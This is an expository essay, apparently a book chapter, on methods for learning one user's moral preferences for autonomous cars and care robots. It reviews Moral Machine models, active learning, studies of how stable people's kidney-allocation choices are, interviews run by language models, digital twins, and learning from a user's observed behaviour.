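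### Individual models from the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website created by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has collected tens of millions of moral choices. A session presents 13 dilemmas in which an autonomous car's brakes have failed and the visitor decides whether it stays on course or swerves, and therefore who dies. The possible victims include children, pregnant women, doctors, athletes and dogs, either in the car or on the crossing, and some pedestrians are crossing against the light. The website is best known for its comparisons between countries, but researchers have also used the answers to model individual visitors.

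Noothigattu and colleagues estimated a separate set of weights for each of 1,303,778 people from about 18.3 million choices. Their formula uses the normal (bell) curve instead of the logistic curve, which makes little difference. For example, a total of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.60. They then averaged everybody's weights into one set, so that a car could quickly choose the outcome that society would find least bad.

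A machine that serves one person needs that person's individual weights, but these are the weakest part of the model. Visitors answered about 14 questions on average, and the model has 23 weights. With fewer answers than weights, very different sets of weights can usually fit the same person's choices perfectly. Averaging over a million people hides much of this error, but it would remain in a model of a single user. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few for truly accurate personal models.

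In a simulation with 20 artificial voters and ten considerations, models trained on 30 answers from each voter picked the right group winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92.4%. A related project gives better evidence about individuals. People involved with a food charity in Pittsburgh compared organisations that might receive a donation, and many answered up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Personal weights therefore seem learnable when the user is patient and well informed and the decisions are all of one kind, though buyers of a new car may have less patience for so many questions.

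Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) reduce the number of questions a person must answer by using other people's answers. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* describes a hierarchical model in which each person's weights vary around the average for a group, such as a country. The model estimates the group's average, the spread around it, and how the weights correlate. For example, people who give a high weight to infants probably also give one to pregnant women, so a person's answers about infants help predict her missing answers about pregnant women.

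A simplified case with one weight shows how the borrowing works. Suppose the group's average weight for health is 1.0, with a variance of 0.25 between people, and a new user's few answers point to 2.0, with an error variance of 0.75. The best estimate averages the two figures, counting each in proportion to one divided by its variance. The group's figure therefore counts three times as much as hers, and the estimate is 1.25. If she answers nine times as many questions and they still point to 2.0, her error variance falls to about 0.083. Her figure then counts three times as much as the group's, and the estimate rises to 1.75.

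Kim and colleagues trained their model on each person's first eight answers and tested it on the other five. It predicted those five better than three simpler models, including one that treated each person as unrelated to everyone else, and it improved as the group grew from 4 to 128 people. Using the group's answers to help estimate one person's values is probably the right approach when answers are scarce, but the errors fall mostly on unusual people. Eight questions are enough for a good profile of a user who shares the group's views. If she disagrees with the group, her profile will partly reflect its views until she has disagreed many times.

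All these models include only the considerations that the designer has listed. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) compared simple choice models of Moral Machine answers with a neural network, which can find patterns that nobody has specified. The network predicted the answers better, but adding features to a choice model closed much of the gap. So a good part of what looks like randomness in people's choices may come from considerations missing from the list.

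### Choosing the next question

Users will answer only so many questions, and random selection uses up too many of them on easy cases. In active learning, the program uses the answers so far to pick the question that should be most informative. One method looks for two options that score almost equally under the current weights. A Bayesian method looks for a question to which the profiles that are still plausible predict different answers.

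The two methods can lead to different questions. Suppose the program considers the autonomy-first and health-first profiles equally likely, and both kinds of user would choose between two bedtimes at random. The program can't predict the answer, so the first method ranks the question highly, but the answer would reveal nothing about the profile. If 80% of autonomy-first users and 30% of health-first users would choose "leave me alone" over "check on me", that question yields on average 0.19 bits of information about the profile, where one bit would settle which profile is right. If 95% of autonomy-first users but only 10% of health-first users would refuse to let the robot call a doctor against their wishes, asking about that yields 0.62 bits, more than three times as much.

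Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) compared both methods with random questioning in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They asked simulated users, whose true weights they knew, up to 50 questions each. Active learning was more accurate than random questioning for the same number of questions, as long as a user's weights stayed fixed and the program had the right kind of model.

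They then made the users more like people. Some changed their weights partway through, for example by keeping only the most important consideration. With five considerations, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questioning again. With ten considerations and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit weights the user no longer had.

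Other simulated users followed if-then rules, such as favouring any patient over 50 whatever the exact age, while the program assumed that they added up weights. Active learning had little or no advantage with these users. The Bayesian method kept its advantage when users were inconsistent only in their final answers, mostly on close calls, but lost almost all of it when their weights varied from one question to the next.

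These results don't show how often real users behave in any of these ways, but they do suggest mixing some random questions in with the chosen ones as an easy precaution. If the weights predict the answers to the random questions badly, the user has changed or the model is wrong, and cleverly chosen questions won't fix either problem.

### When people reverse their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated choices. The researchers analysed data from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

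In the second study, people departed from their own usual answer less than 1% of the time on three easy choices, where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six choices. The paper's summary gives a range of 10% to 18% for controversial choices across the two studies, but the detailed results range from about 10% to 14%.

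Someone who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers in about 24% of all pairs of sittings (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A machine that asked her only once would have a 14% chance of recording the answer she usually rejects.

Close calls explain people's inconsistent answers better than carelessness does. People switched between two patients more often when their weights rated the two nearly equally, and the gap between the ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the stability of the answers. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern among 1,727 American visitors to the Moral Machine, who took longest over the dilemmas that the model put near 50–50. The evidence also counts against carelessness, because people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, in one case 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. In the second study, a confirmation window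 let them change each answer, and they did so less than 2% of the time.

The logistic choice model allows for reversals of this kind. The care robot's user, with her probability of 0.60, would contradict herself in 48% of pairs of sittings even if her weights stayed the same. A change in the weights would be more worrying. To test for one, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of patient pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73%. For a simulated person who always followed the same rules, agreement was 89%, so learning from only 60 answers explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it.

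People resembled themselves only seven points more than they resembled strangers, which is a surprisingly small difference. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because each model of the same person used data from one session, while the models of different people used data from all their sessions. With equal amounts of data, people would probably resemble themselves more than these figures suggest.

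Hard questions reveal much more than easy ones about how a user trades one value against another, but people answer the hard ones less consistently. A program that seeks out close calls will therefore collect its user's least stable answers. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating important questions at different times, which adds to the number of questions that active learning was supposed to reduce.

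### Changes of mind

A machine should ignore reversals that are slips, but if it also ignored changes of mind, it would keep acting on opinions its user had given up. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tried to separate the two with a larger kidney study. They analysed answers from 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, each with 60 choices between patients who could differ in eight ways. On average, people changed their answers to repeated choices 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice.

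The researchers measured how stable each person's answers were, and also how stable the models trained on each session were. They split both measures at the median, which gave four groups:

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable answers** | 147 people, who began with few considerations and came to rely more on the most important one | 49 people, who narrowed down in the same way from a broader start |
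| **Unstable answers** | 55 people, who used many considerations throughout and changed their weights little | 153 people, who used many considerations and changed their weights a great deal |

A median split puts about half the sample in the "unstable" group however stable people are, so group sizes don't show how common instability is. With one type of model, trained separately for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. Predictions for the doubly unstable group also tended to get worse as more questions passed after training. A profile built in one session at the time of purchase might work well for weeks for some users but soon go out of date for others.

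It is still hard to say which changes a machine should follow. People who came to rely on one consideration may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired by the fourth session and looking for a shortcut. Their choices would look the same in either case. The machine should rely on their later answers if they were learning and their earlier ones if they were tired. Statistical methods exist for both cases, such as giving more weight to recent answers or discounting random errors, but the designer first has to know which case applies. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show this and that people would have to give their reasons.

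### Everyday driving

Scenarios about kidneys and failed brakes involve life and death, but most driving decisions do not. In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) propose replacing such scenarios with ordinary traffic situations. They repeat Himmelreich's argument that ordinary driving choices matter because a whole fleet makes them. They add that serious accidents tend to begin with small bad decisions, and that a car trained only on disasters would miss warning signs such as a driver repeatedly changing lanes without signalling.

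Their scenarios follow the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which holds that people judge a situation by the character and intentions of the person acting, the act itself, and the result. In traffic, the deed is good if it follows the rules and the consequence is good if nobody crashes. Each of the three can be good or bad, so every scenario has eight versions. In one scenario, a driver who tends either to help or to harm other road users comes to a stop sign, stops or fails to stop, then gets to work on time or collides with a truck. The team built six scenarios in virtual reality and tried them out on 125 people over a year.

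*Morality on the road* (2025), the first test of the model in traffic, used two written scenarios and 274 participants with at least a master's degree in philosophy. The researchers chose philosophers as the most detail-oriented critics available, according to their university, NC State (2025). In one scenario, a caring or abusive parent who is late for the school run reaches a yellow light and either stops or speeds up. In the other, a son drives his disabled mother's cat to an animal hospital. Each philosopher read one version of each scenario and rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10.

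A good deed raised the rating by 2.73 points on average, a good consequence by 1.08, and a good agent by about 2.1 (inferred from the published statistics). The effect of a good deed also depended on the agent. At the yellow light, stopping raised the rating of a caring parent from 4.6 to 7.8, but that of an abusive parent only from 2.9 to 4.7. A model with one fixed weight for obeying the rules would miss this difference, and would need an extra term for the combination of a good driver and a good deed.

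The model accounted for about half the variation in ratings of the school scenario but only about 8% for the cat scenario. The cat result was no better than chance, and the researchers dropped that scenario from their later tests. The evidence that the model works in traffic therefore comes mostly from one scenario, which involves a yellow light.

The researchers also sorted the philosophers by ethical outlook: 159 leaned towards virtue ethics, which puts character first, 78 towards utilitarianism and 37 towards deontology. They expected each group to give most weight to the component that matched its outlook, but found no significant difference. This is further reason to doubt that a machine could work out what to do in a particular case from a test of someone's general moral outlook. *Morality on the road* suggests, more hopefully, that people of all persuasions share intuitions about traffic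 and that cars could follow them. That may be so, but two ratings per person are too few to estimate three personal weights, so the study could easily have missed real differences between individuals.

Using these weights to choose an action is also difficult. When a car decides whether to brake or accelerate at a yellow light, its passenger's character is the same in both cases, so the difference in the logistic formula is zero and the weight for the agent drops out, unless the model includes combinations such as the one above. Character would matter more when the car has to judge other drivers. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that the car could infer other drivers' intentions from how they drive, but admit that someone who weaves through traffic with the horn blaring may be rushing a patient to hospital.

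### Are dilemmas poor measuring tools?

The Moral Machine descends from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Cecchini and colleagues object that people find such cases hard to imagine and sometimes funny, and so may not answer as they would with real lives at stake. The outcomes in the dilemmas are also certain, whereas a real car has to act on risks. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that their data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm, which the ethical knob needs to compare options. They also acknowledge that letting gender or profession help decide who lives is contentious. If visitors have to choose between a male executive and a female doctor, their choices will produce weights for sex and status even if they think a car should ignore both.

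These are good reasons not to build a car's profile from the Moral Machine, but weaker reasons to give up scenario choices, because the same formula works for food donations and a designer could ask about overtaking a cyclist or letting another car merge, with the risks stated. But even a realistic scenario can fail, as the one about driving a cat to the vet did. The philosophers also learned how each journey ended, so some may have blamed a driver for bad luck, which a car can't take into account when it chooses.

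The psychologist Paul Conway argues in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that dilemmas help researchers study the mental processes behind moral judgement, though he grants that they don't reveal whether ordinary people are utilitarians or deontologists. Guy Kahane replies that the dilemmas people care about go far beyond trolley cases. Both may be right, but Conway's defence is of little use to a carmaker, who needs to predict what a customer would want in traffic more than to understand how she decides.

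To test the objection, researchers would have to learn a person's weights from dilemmas and then check whether they predict what that person does in other settings. The studies above did not do this. Kim and colleagues predicted answers to more dilemmas from the same website, and the kidney researchers predicted more choices about kidneys. Their results support using value weights for further questions of the same kind, but don't show whether the weights also predict decisions on the road.

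*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises a different objection, which would apply even if the measurements were perfect. Facts about what people prefer don't establish what is right. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the average of a million visitors' answers as ethical. It matters less for a machine that follows its user only in soft ethics, at least until her preferences put other people at risk.

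A value weight also doesn't record the reason behind it. Suppose a user always spares the child. She may do so because a child is less able to get out of the way, or because a child has the most life ahead. If her reason is the first, she would presumably also want the car to protect an old man with a walking frame, but if it is the second, she might not. Her answers about children fit both reasons equally well, so the simplest way to find out her reason is to ask her.

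## Interviews in which users explain their values

In an interview, a user can say which considerations matter to her, why, and when they stop mattering. When the care robot's user was still in bed at ten, the choice model gave only a 60% probability that she would choose to be left alone, which gives the robot little guidance.

In an interview, a user might explain that she reads until two in the morning, so the robot should not disturb her before noon unless she is lying on the floor or has missed her heart tablets. The designer may not have thought of late reading or of the tablets.

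### How people decide who gets a kidney

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of people's reasoning with simple choice models. The researchers interviewed 20 members of the American public online. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee that writes rules for allocating kidneys, and said which facts about a patient should count and which should not. The participants then made three choices, each between two patients, and explained them aloud.

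A script built the first comparison from two considerations the participant had just named, one favouring each patient. The other two comparisons came from the earlier kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which participants had often reversed their answers to them. The interviewees also disagreed on these two, with 14 of the 20 choosing the same patient in one comparison and 12 in the other.

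The usual choice models give each consideration a fixed weight and add up the results. Some interviewees reasoned roughly like this, awarding points to each patient, but ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts before weighing them. One participant considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because he or she thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Four people counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two participants cared about a patient's children only if the children, or the patient, were young.

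A fixed weight can't reproduce a threshold. Suppose a participant thinks that having dependents is worth five extra years of life, however many dependents there are. Between a patient with two dependents who would gain 10 years and a patient with one who would gain 12, she picks the second, because both have dependents. Between a patient with one dependent who would gain 10 years and a patient with none who would gain 14, she picks the patient with the dependent, because five years outweighs the four-year difference. A model that adds a fixed number of years for each dependent would need a number below two to match her first choice and above four to match her second. No number is both, so her consistent choices would look erratic under the model. A designer who had heard her explanation could replace the number of dependents with a yes-or-no entry, and the same formula would then work.

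People also simplified the comparisons in different ways. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it seemed small compared with a five-year difference in life expectancy. In hard cases, eight people decided on the basis of a single consideration, while four added up points. People who agreed that waiting time mattered disagreed about why. Some took it as a sign of urgency, others as a measure of suffering, and others thought it only fair to serve people in order. These reasons would lead to different choices if a patient had waited for years but was in no immediate danger.

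Four participants changed their minds as they talked. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then started using them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision. A survey would have recorded firm answers from all of these participants.

With 20 people and three comparisons each, the study can't show that a model with thresholds would predict choices better. Keswani and colleagues say this needs testing with many more scenarios. They suggest combining if-then rules with a weighted sum for cases the rules don't settle. They also suggest adding short interviews to surveys, since full interviews cost more. Using both methods makes sense because many participants liked the idea of assigning weights but, when asked for them, could only say that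 one thing counted more than another. An interview can reveal which considerations belong in the formula and in what form, and participants' choices between scenarios can then be used to estimate the weights.

### Misselhorn's elder-care robot

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn had already proposed such a combination for a robot that helps frail people in their own homes. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, Misselhorn (2019) calls the design a hybrid because it starts from a fixed set of values and learns how each user weighs them. She developed it as an alternative to Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's care software, which relies on principles drawn from the judgements of ethics experts. She doubts that anyone has the expertise to settle ethical questions for other people, and thinks the least paternalistic way to find out what matters in care is to ask the people concerned.

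The designers would first interview older people about which values they consider relevant to their care. The resulting list might include autonomy, physical health and privacy.

Next, the designers would write scenarios in which these values conflict. One scenario concerns how often and how obtrusively the robot should check on a user who isn't moving. People who fear something happening to them might welcome the attention, while people who prize their autonomy might be annoyed. Another concerns whether the robot should constantly monitor the user's medical condition and report it to a hospital, which sets health against privacy.

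Programmers would then translate the scenarios into a form that the robot can process. During a training phase in the home, the robot would present the scenarios to its own user, ask her to choose among the options, and build an ethical profile from her answers. If she ranked autonomy high and worried little about her health, the robot would be less intrusive when she lay still.

After the training phase, the robot would keep adjusting the profile as the user rates its decisions. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) presents a later version of the design, which adds that the user must be able to override the robot at any time. The robot would also monitor itself, tell the user about faults, and switch itself off if there is a serious safety problem.

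This design uses interviews to find values that matter to older people in general, while the individual user only picks options. She can tell the robot that she ranks autonomy above health, but has no chance to explain the late reading and the heart tablets. Letting her talk during the training phase as well would be a fairly small change, especially since Misselhorn already expects care robots to converse in natural language.

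### Adaptive preferences

People's answers can reflect what they have learned to expect. Misselhorn takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum the idea of adaptive preferences, which are preferences deformed by poverty, bad social conditions or political oppression. In elder care, some people believe they don't deserve certain treatments. In extreme cases, they feel so useless to society that they doubt their right to live.

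Suppose a robot asks a woman who lacks confidence whether it should check on her when she hasn't moved for an hour. She says not to bother, and the robot concludes that she values her autonomy. A confident woman who simply likes quiet would give the same answer, and the robot would treat the two alike.

Misselhorn proposes two safeguards against this. One is to have people talk through their answers instead of just recording them, either in an interview or in a focus group that includes ethicists. If a woman says she doesn't want to be a nuisance, an interviewer could ask whether she would want the robot to check on a friend in the same position. Her reply might show whether she dislikes being checked on or thinks she isn't worth the trouble.

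The other safeguard is the capability approach, which Nussbaum developed with the economist Amartya Sen. It identifies what people need to flourish and are morally entitled to, including life, bodily health and integrity, the use of their minds and senses, and the chance to form their own idea of a good life. These capabilities provide the framework for the robot's list of values, so health stays on the list even if every interviewee dismisses it.

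Both safeguards work better for the list than for the individual profile. A user who feels worthless can choose against her own health in every training scenario and push its weight close to zero, and she trains the robot without a focus group. The designer could set a minimum weight for health, but then the robot would also pester the woman who likes quiet. Someone would have to judge which users' wishes are adaptive, and that brings back some of the paternalism that Misselhorn wanted to avoid. The best option is probably for the robot to ask for reasons when a user's answers consistently put her at risk.

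### Language models as interviewers

Interviewing every buyer of a robot used to be too expensive, but a language model can now do it cheaply. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new questions. The study had 388 participants and three tasks, one of which was about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

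The 121 people who did the moral task were in four groups of about 30. GPT-4 asked one group open-ended questions, asked another yes-or-no questions, and gave a third invented cases to judge. People in the fourth group wrote a paragraph about their views without an interviewer. Everyone then judged a set of new cases. For each case, GPT-4 used the transcript or paragraph to estimate the probability that the person would approve of the theft. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person approved and 0.2 if not. The researchers also tracked how quickly the score rose during the interview.

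Predictions based on the interviews were significantly better than those GPT-4 made with no information about the person. Yes-or-no questions also led to better predictions than the written paragraphs did, but the groups in the moral task were too small to rule out chance. The study therefore shows that a five-minute interview reveals something about a person's view of theft, but it doesn't show that the interview reveals more than the person could have written down alone.

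The transcripts show that conversation brings up considerations nobody listed. When GPT-4 asked one participant about stealing from a large corporation to feed a family, the participant had no problem with it, but added that stealing to get back at the corporation would be a problem. People who wrote paragraphs tended to overestimate how much they had covered. In the moral task, they rated their coverage at 5.4 out of 7 on average before seeing the test cases and 4.8 afterwards. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one may well ask better questions.

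Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used interviews to collect values that could guide a chatbot for everybody, but their method could also describe a single user's values. They recruited 500 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked each participant what an AI should consider when answering a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion.

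People often began with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot then asked what good thing the rule was meant to protect, or what the person paid attention to when making similar choices. If that failed, it asked for a story from the person's own life or about someone they admired. It summarised the answers on a "values card" with a title, a short description and a list of things the person attends to when choosing. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97% ended up with a card, including people who had started with statements like "Abortion is murder". The whole process took a median of 15 minutes.

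Cards are more specific than the names of values. In the paper's example, "honesty" becomes three cards: matching claims to the strength of the evidence, choosing words that the listener won't misread, and speaking from the heart even when it feels risky. A care robot telling its user about a worrying blood pressure reading would behave differently under each card, but a single weight for honesty would not capture the difference.

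The process made 89.1% of participants feel well represented. This is encouraging, but people can also feel well described by vague statements, such as those in horoscopes. The researchers did not test whether a participant's card predicts her choices. A machine that acts for a user needs to predict her choices more than it needs a description she likes.

### Agents built from interviews

A digital twin is a language model that uses information about one person to answer as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each adult for about two hours about their life story and their views on social issues. It asked a fixed set of questions from an existing research project and added its own follow-ups. The transcripts averaged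 6,491 words.

The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, twice, two weeks apart. In a revised version of the study, the researchers gave the interview transcripts to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and had it predict each person's answers to 150 of the questions. People matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so that figure is a reasonable benchmark. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% each method closed.

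| Information about the person | Correct answers | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics, such as age and party | 60.4% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An interview therefore reveals a good deal about a person's opinions, including some things a survey misses, since the two together are more accurate than either alone. The interview may not need to last two hours, because accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript.

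The interview-based twins were worse at predicting behaviour. Participants played five economic games with real money, including one in which a player decides how much to share with another person. These games were the study's closest measure of moral conduct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-based twins' predictions were off by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The two-hour interviews did not help the model predict how generous or trusting a particular person would be. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

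Other tests of digital twins have been less favourable. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions and reported that the twins were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people reproducing their own answers. Ratios of this kind make the twins look better than they are. In Park's study, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same measure.

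For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects including fairness, privacy and politics. They measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer came to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. The twins scored 0.748 on average. A model given only the person's demographics scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

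The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which is high when high-scoring people have high-scoring twins. The average correlation was 0.20, which is weak but a real improvement on the 0.15 for demographics alone.

Park's twins may have done better because the model was newer or because the interviews covered related subjects. Peng and colleagues also suspect that earlier tests used well-known surveys and experiments that the language models had seen in training. For a machine that must make choices its user never discussed, the new studies are probably the better guide. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Twins reproduced a person's broad pattern of answers when they had rich, relevant information, but their decisions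 were more like those of the calculating agent of economic theory than those of a human being. A care robot with that flaw might refuse to let its user lend money to a neighbour who was unlikely to repay it, even if the user had always been generous.

### One person or the average

A model can predict a group's overall preferences well and still be wrong about many of its members. Suppose 70 out of 100 users want the robot to check on them and 30 want to be left alone. A model that assigns "check" to 70 users at random gets the proportions exactly right, but on average it is right about only 58 of the 100 users (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A model that predicts "check" for everyone is right about 70, although it gets the proportions wrong and is wrong about everyone who wants to be left alone.

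Researchers who use twins to replace survey respondents want to predict how a group will respond, so their successes can mislead a robot designer. In Park's study, participants also did five psychology experiments. The twins built from interviews and survey answers predicted well which experiments would have large effects, with a correlation of 0.92, though they typically overestimated the size of the effects about fivefold. This result is little evidence of how well a twin predicts any one participant. A user's machine has to predict her answers better than a method that ignores her, on the questions where she differs from most people.

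*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that language models agreed with people's average judgements of 30 moral scenarios, but agreed less after small changes in wording that altered the meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two as equally moral. Newer models may handle this better. The weakness would be serious in an interview-based profile, because an exception can depend on a single word. For example, a user who wants to be left alone on the sofa may want help at once if she is on the floor.

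### Leading questions

An interviewer's wording can influence the answers. Almost anyone asked "You'd want to be safe, wouldn't you?" will sound concerned about safety. Language models may also have moral leanings that affect what they ask. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), they tend to judge by consequences and to avoid harm. A model with these leanings might ask a user a lot about risks and very little about promises or dignity.

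To check whether their interviews had changed people's views, Li and colleagues compared the share of people who approved of each test case after talking to GPT-4 with the share who approved after writing a paragraph. They found no systematic difference, which suggests that the interviews did not push people in one general direction. However, the shares could also have stayed the same if the interviews had made some people stricter and others more lenient.

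The study by Klingefjord and colleagues was more exposed to this problem. After the interviews, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about people who moved from one value to another, and told it to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants then judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

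A fixed list of neutral opening questions, like the one in Park's interviews, reduces the questions' influence on users' answers. The designer can also vary the order, so that half of the users discuss being neglected first and the other half start with being disturbed. If the two halves have different profiles, the order of the questions is affecting the answers.

### Stereotypes in place of answers

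A language model will answer a question about a user even when the interview transcript contains nothing relevant. In Park's study, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For the rest, the model had to rely on information about people in general, or about people of the same age, race or party. The review of language model psychometrics reports that when a prompt mentions someone's political identity, models produce moral reasons to match it. A user who votes conservative could therefore get a robot with typical conservative views on subjects she never mentioned.

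Park and colleagues tested for stereotyping by checking whether a twin agreed more with the real person or with a prediction from age, gender, race, ideology and party. Twins based on a short paragraph that people had written about themselves agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points. Twins based on the interview and survey answers, which gave more information, agreed more with the person, but only by 3.6 points.

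Developers could also require the machine to point to the interview passage that supports its choice, and to ask the user when it can't find one. They would need real users to test this. Li and colleagues tried replacing their participants with simulated people, such as one who subscribed to "a Kantian code of ethics". The simulations showed which interview methods worked best for recommending articles and checking email addresses, but not for the moral task.

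### Reasons invented afterwards

People sometimes decide by feeling and look for a reason only when somebody asks. A user who spares the child in a crash scenario may give the sensible-sounding reason that a child can't jump out of the way, when in fact she couldn't bear to choose otherwise. Keswani and colleagues concede that their interviews can't reveal considerations that affected a choice but went unmentioned. People can also misstate simple rules. In Li's email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted one that ended in .edu.

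The machine can test a user's stated reason by treating it as a prediction about her other choices. If she says she would spare children because they can't get out of the way, she should also protect an old man with a walking frame. The machine can present that case some days later, among unrelated ones, so that she isn't just trying to agree with her earlier answer. If her choice fits her reason, the machine can rely more on that reason. If not, it can show her the conflict and ask whether she stands by the reason or the choice.

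*AI and My Values* (2026) tried a similar conversation. The researchers used people's casual chats with a chatbot to chart each person's values. Where the chart differed from the person's own description, they asked whether the difference revealed a blind spot or a mistake by the AI. This lets users correct the machine, but they may not recognize their own blind spots.

Users may also give better reasons when asked about real choices than when asked about principles. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people find it harder to claim a value they have never lived by when the interviewer asks what they paid attention to as they made a choice. If a user says she would always stop to help a stranded driver, the interviewer can ask what she did the last time she saw one. But her answer is still her own account, and she may remember acting better than she did.

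## Learning a user's values from observed behaviour

A user may describe how she treated a stranded driver too favourably, a problem that a record of what she did would avoid. In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni (2017) propose an "ethics bot", a program that would work from such records. It would go through thousands of pieces of information about one person's acts, some public on the internet and others stored on her own devices. It would then infer her moral preferences and instruct her machines to follow them.

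In their example, a person buys recycled paper, drives a Prius, gives money to the Sierra Club (an American environmental organisation), prefers local food and never buys Styrofoam cups. The bot infers that she cares a lot about the environment. It tells her driverless car to buy only environmentally friendly fuel, run the air conditioning only in hot weather and turn off the engine at stops. She doesn't have to answer questions or change any settings, which Etzioni and Etzioni consider a major advantage because most people leave settings at their defaults.

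The ethics bot was a research proposal in 2017, but Etzioni and Etzioni describe the Nest thermostat as a very simple one that already existed. It observes for a week how warm a household likes its rooms, then keeps them that way and saves energy when its motion sensor detects nobody at home. Its task is easy because it observes and controls the same thing. A household may keep its rooms cool to protect the climate or to save money, and the thermostat works equally well in either case. The reason matters for the ethics bot because it applies a preference observed in shopping to driving. If the owner of the Prius bought it for its low running costs, she won't want her next car to choose a more expensive fuel.

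Etzioni and Etzioni would let the bot decide only questions of soft ethics, meaning those the law leaves open, so a car would not speed past schools just because its owner does. Where law and personal choice mix, the bot would work within the legal limit. For example, every car must yield to pedestrians, but the bot could determine how much extra room to give them.

Some writers are sceptical of cars that would learn all their ethics by watching drivers, because they would pick up whatever is common, including speeding and tailgating. Crashes are also too rare to learn from. In the United States in 2013 there were 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, or one injury per 1.3 million miles, so a car would have to follow one person for several lifetimes to see enough crashes. Observation is more promising for everyday conduct, where a single week can supply thousands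 of examples.

Etzioni and Etzioni say little about how the bot would infer preferences from acts. Robotics researchers have developed two main methods, imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning.

### Copying the actions

In imitation learning, a computer records the situation and the demonstrator's action many times a second. The programmer then trains a model to predict the action from the situation. Finally, the model takes over the controls and, at each moment, predicts what the demonstrator would do and does it.

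Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tried this on the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person steered a kart round a track floating in space. The computer shrank each game image to 25 by 19 pixels and stored it with the joystick position, a number from −1 to 1. A model multiplied each pixel's colour values by weights and added up the results to get a steering position. Training found the weights that brought this position closest to the person's, and the model then steered five times a second.

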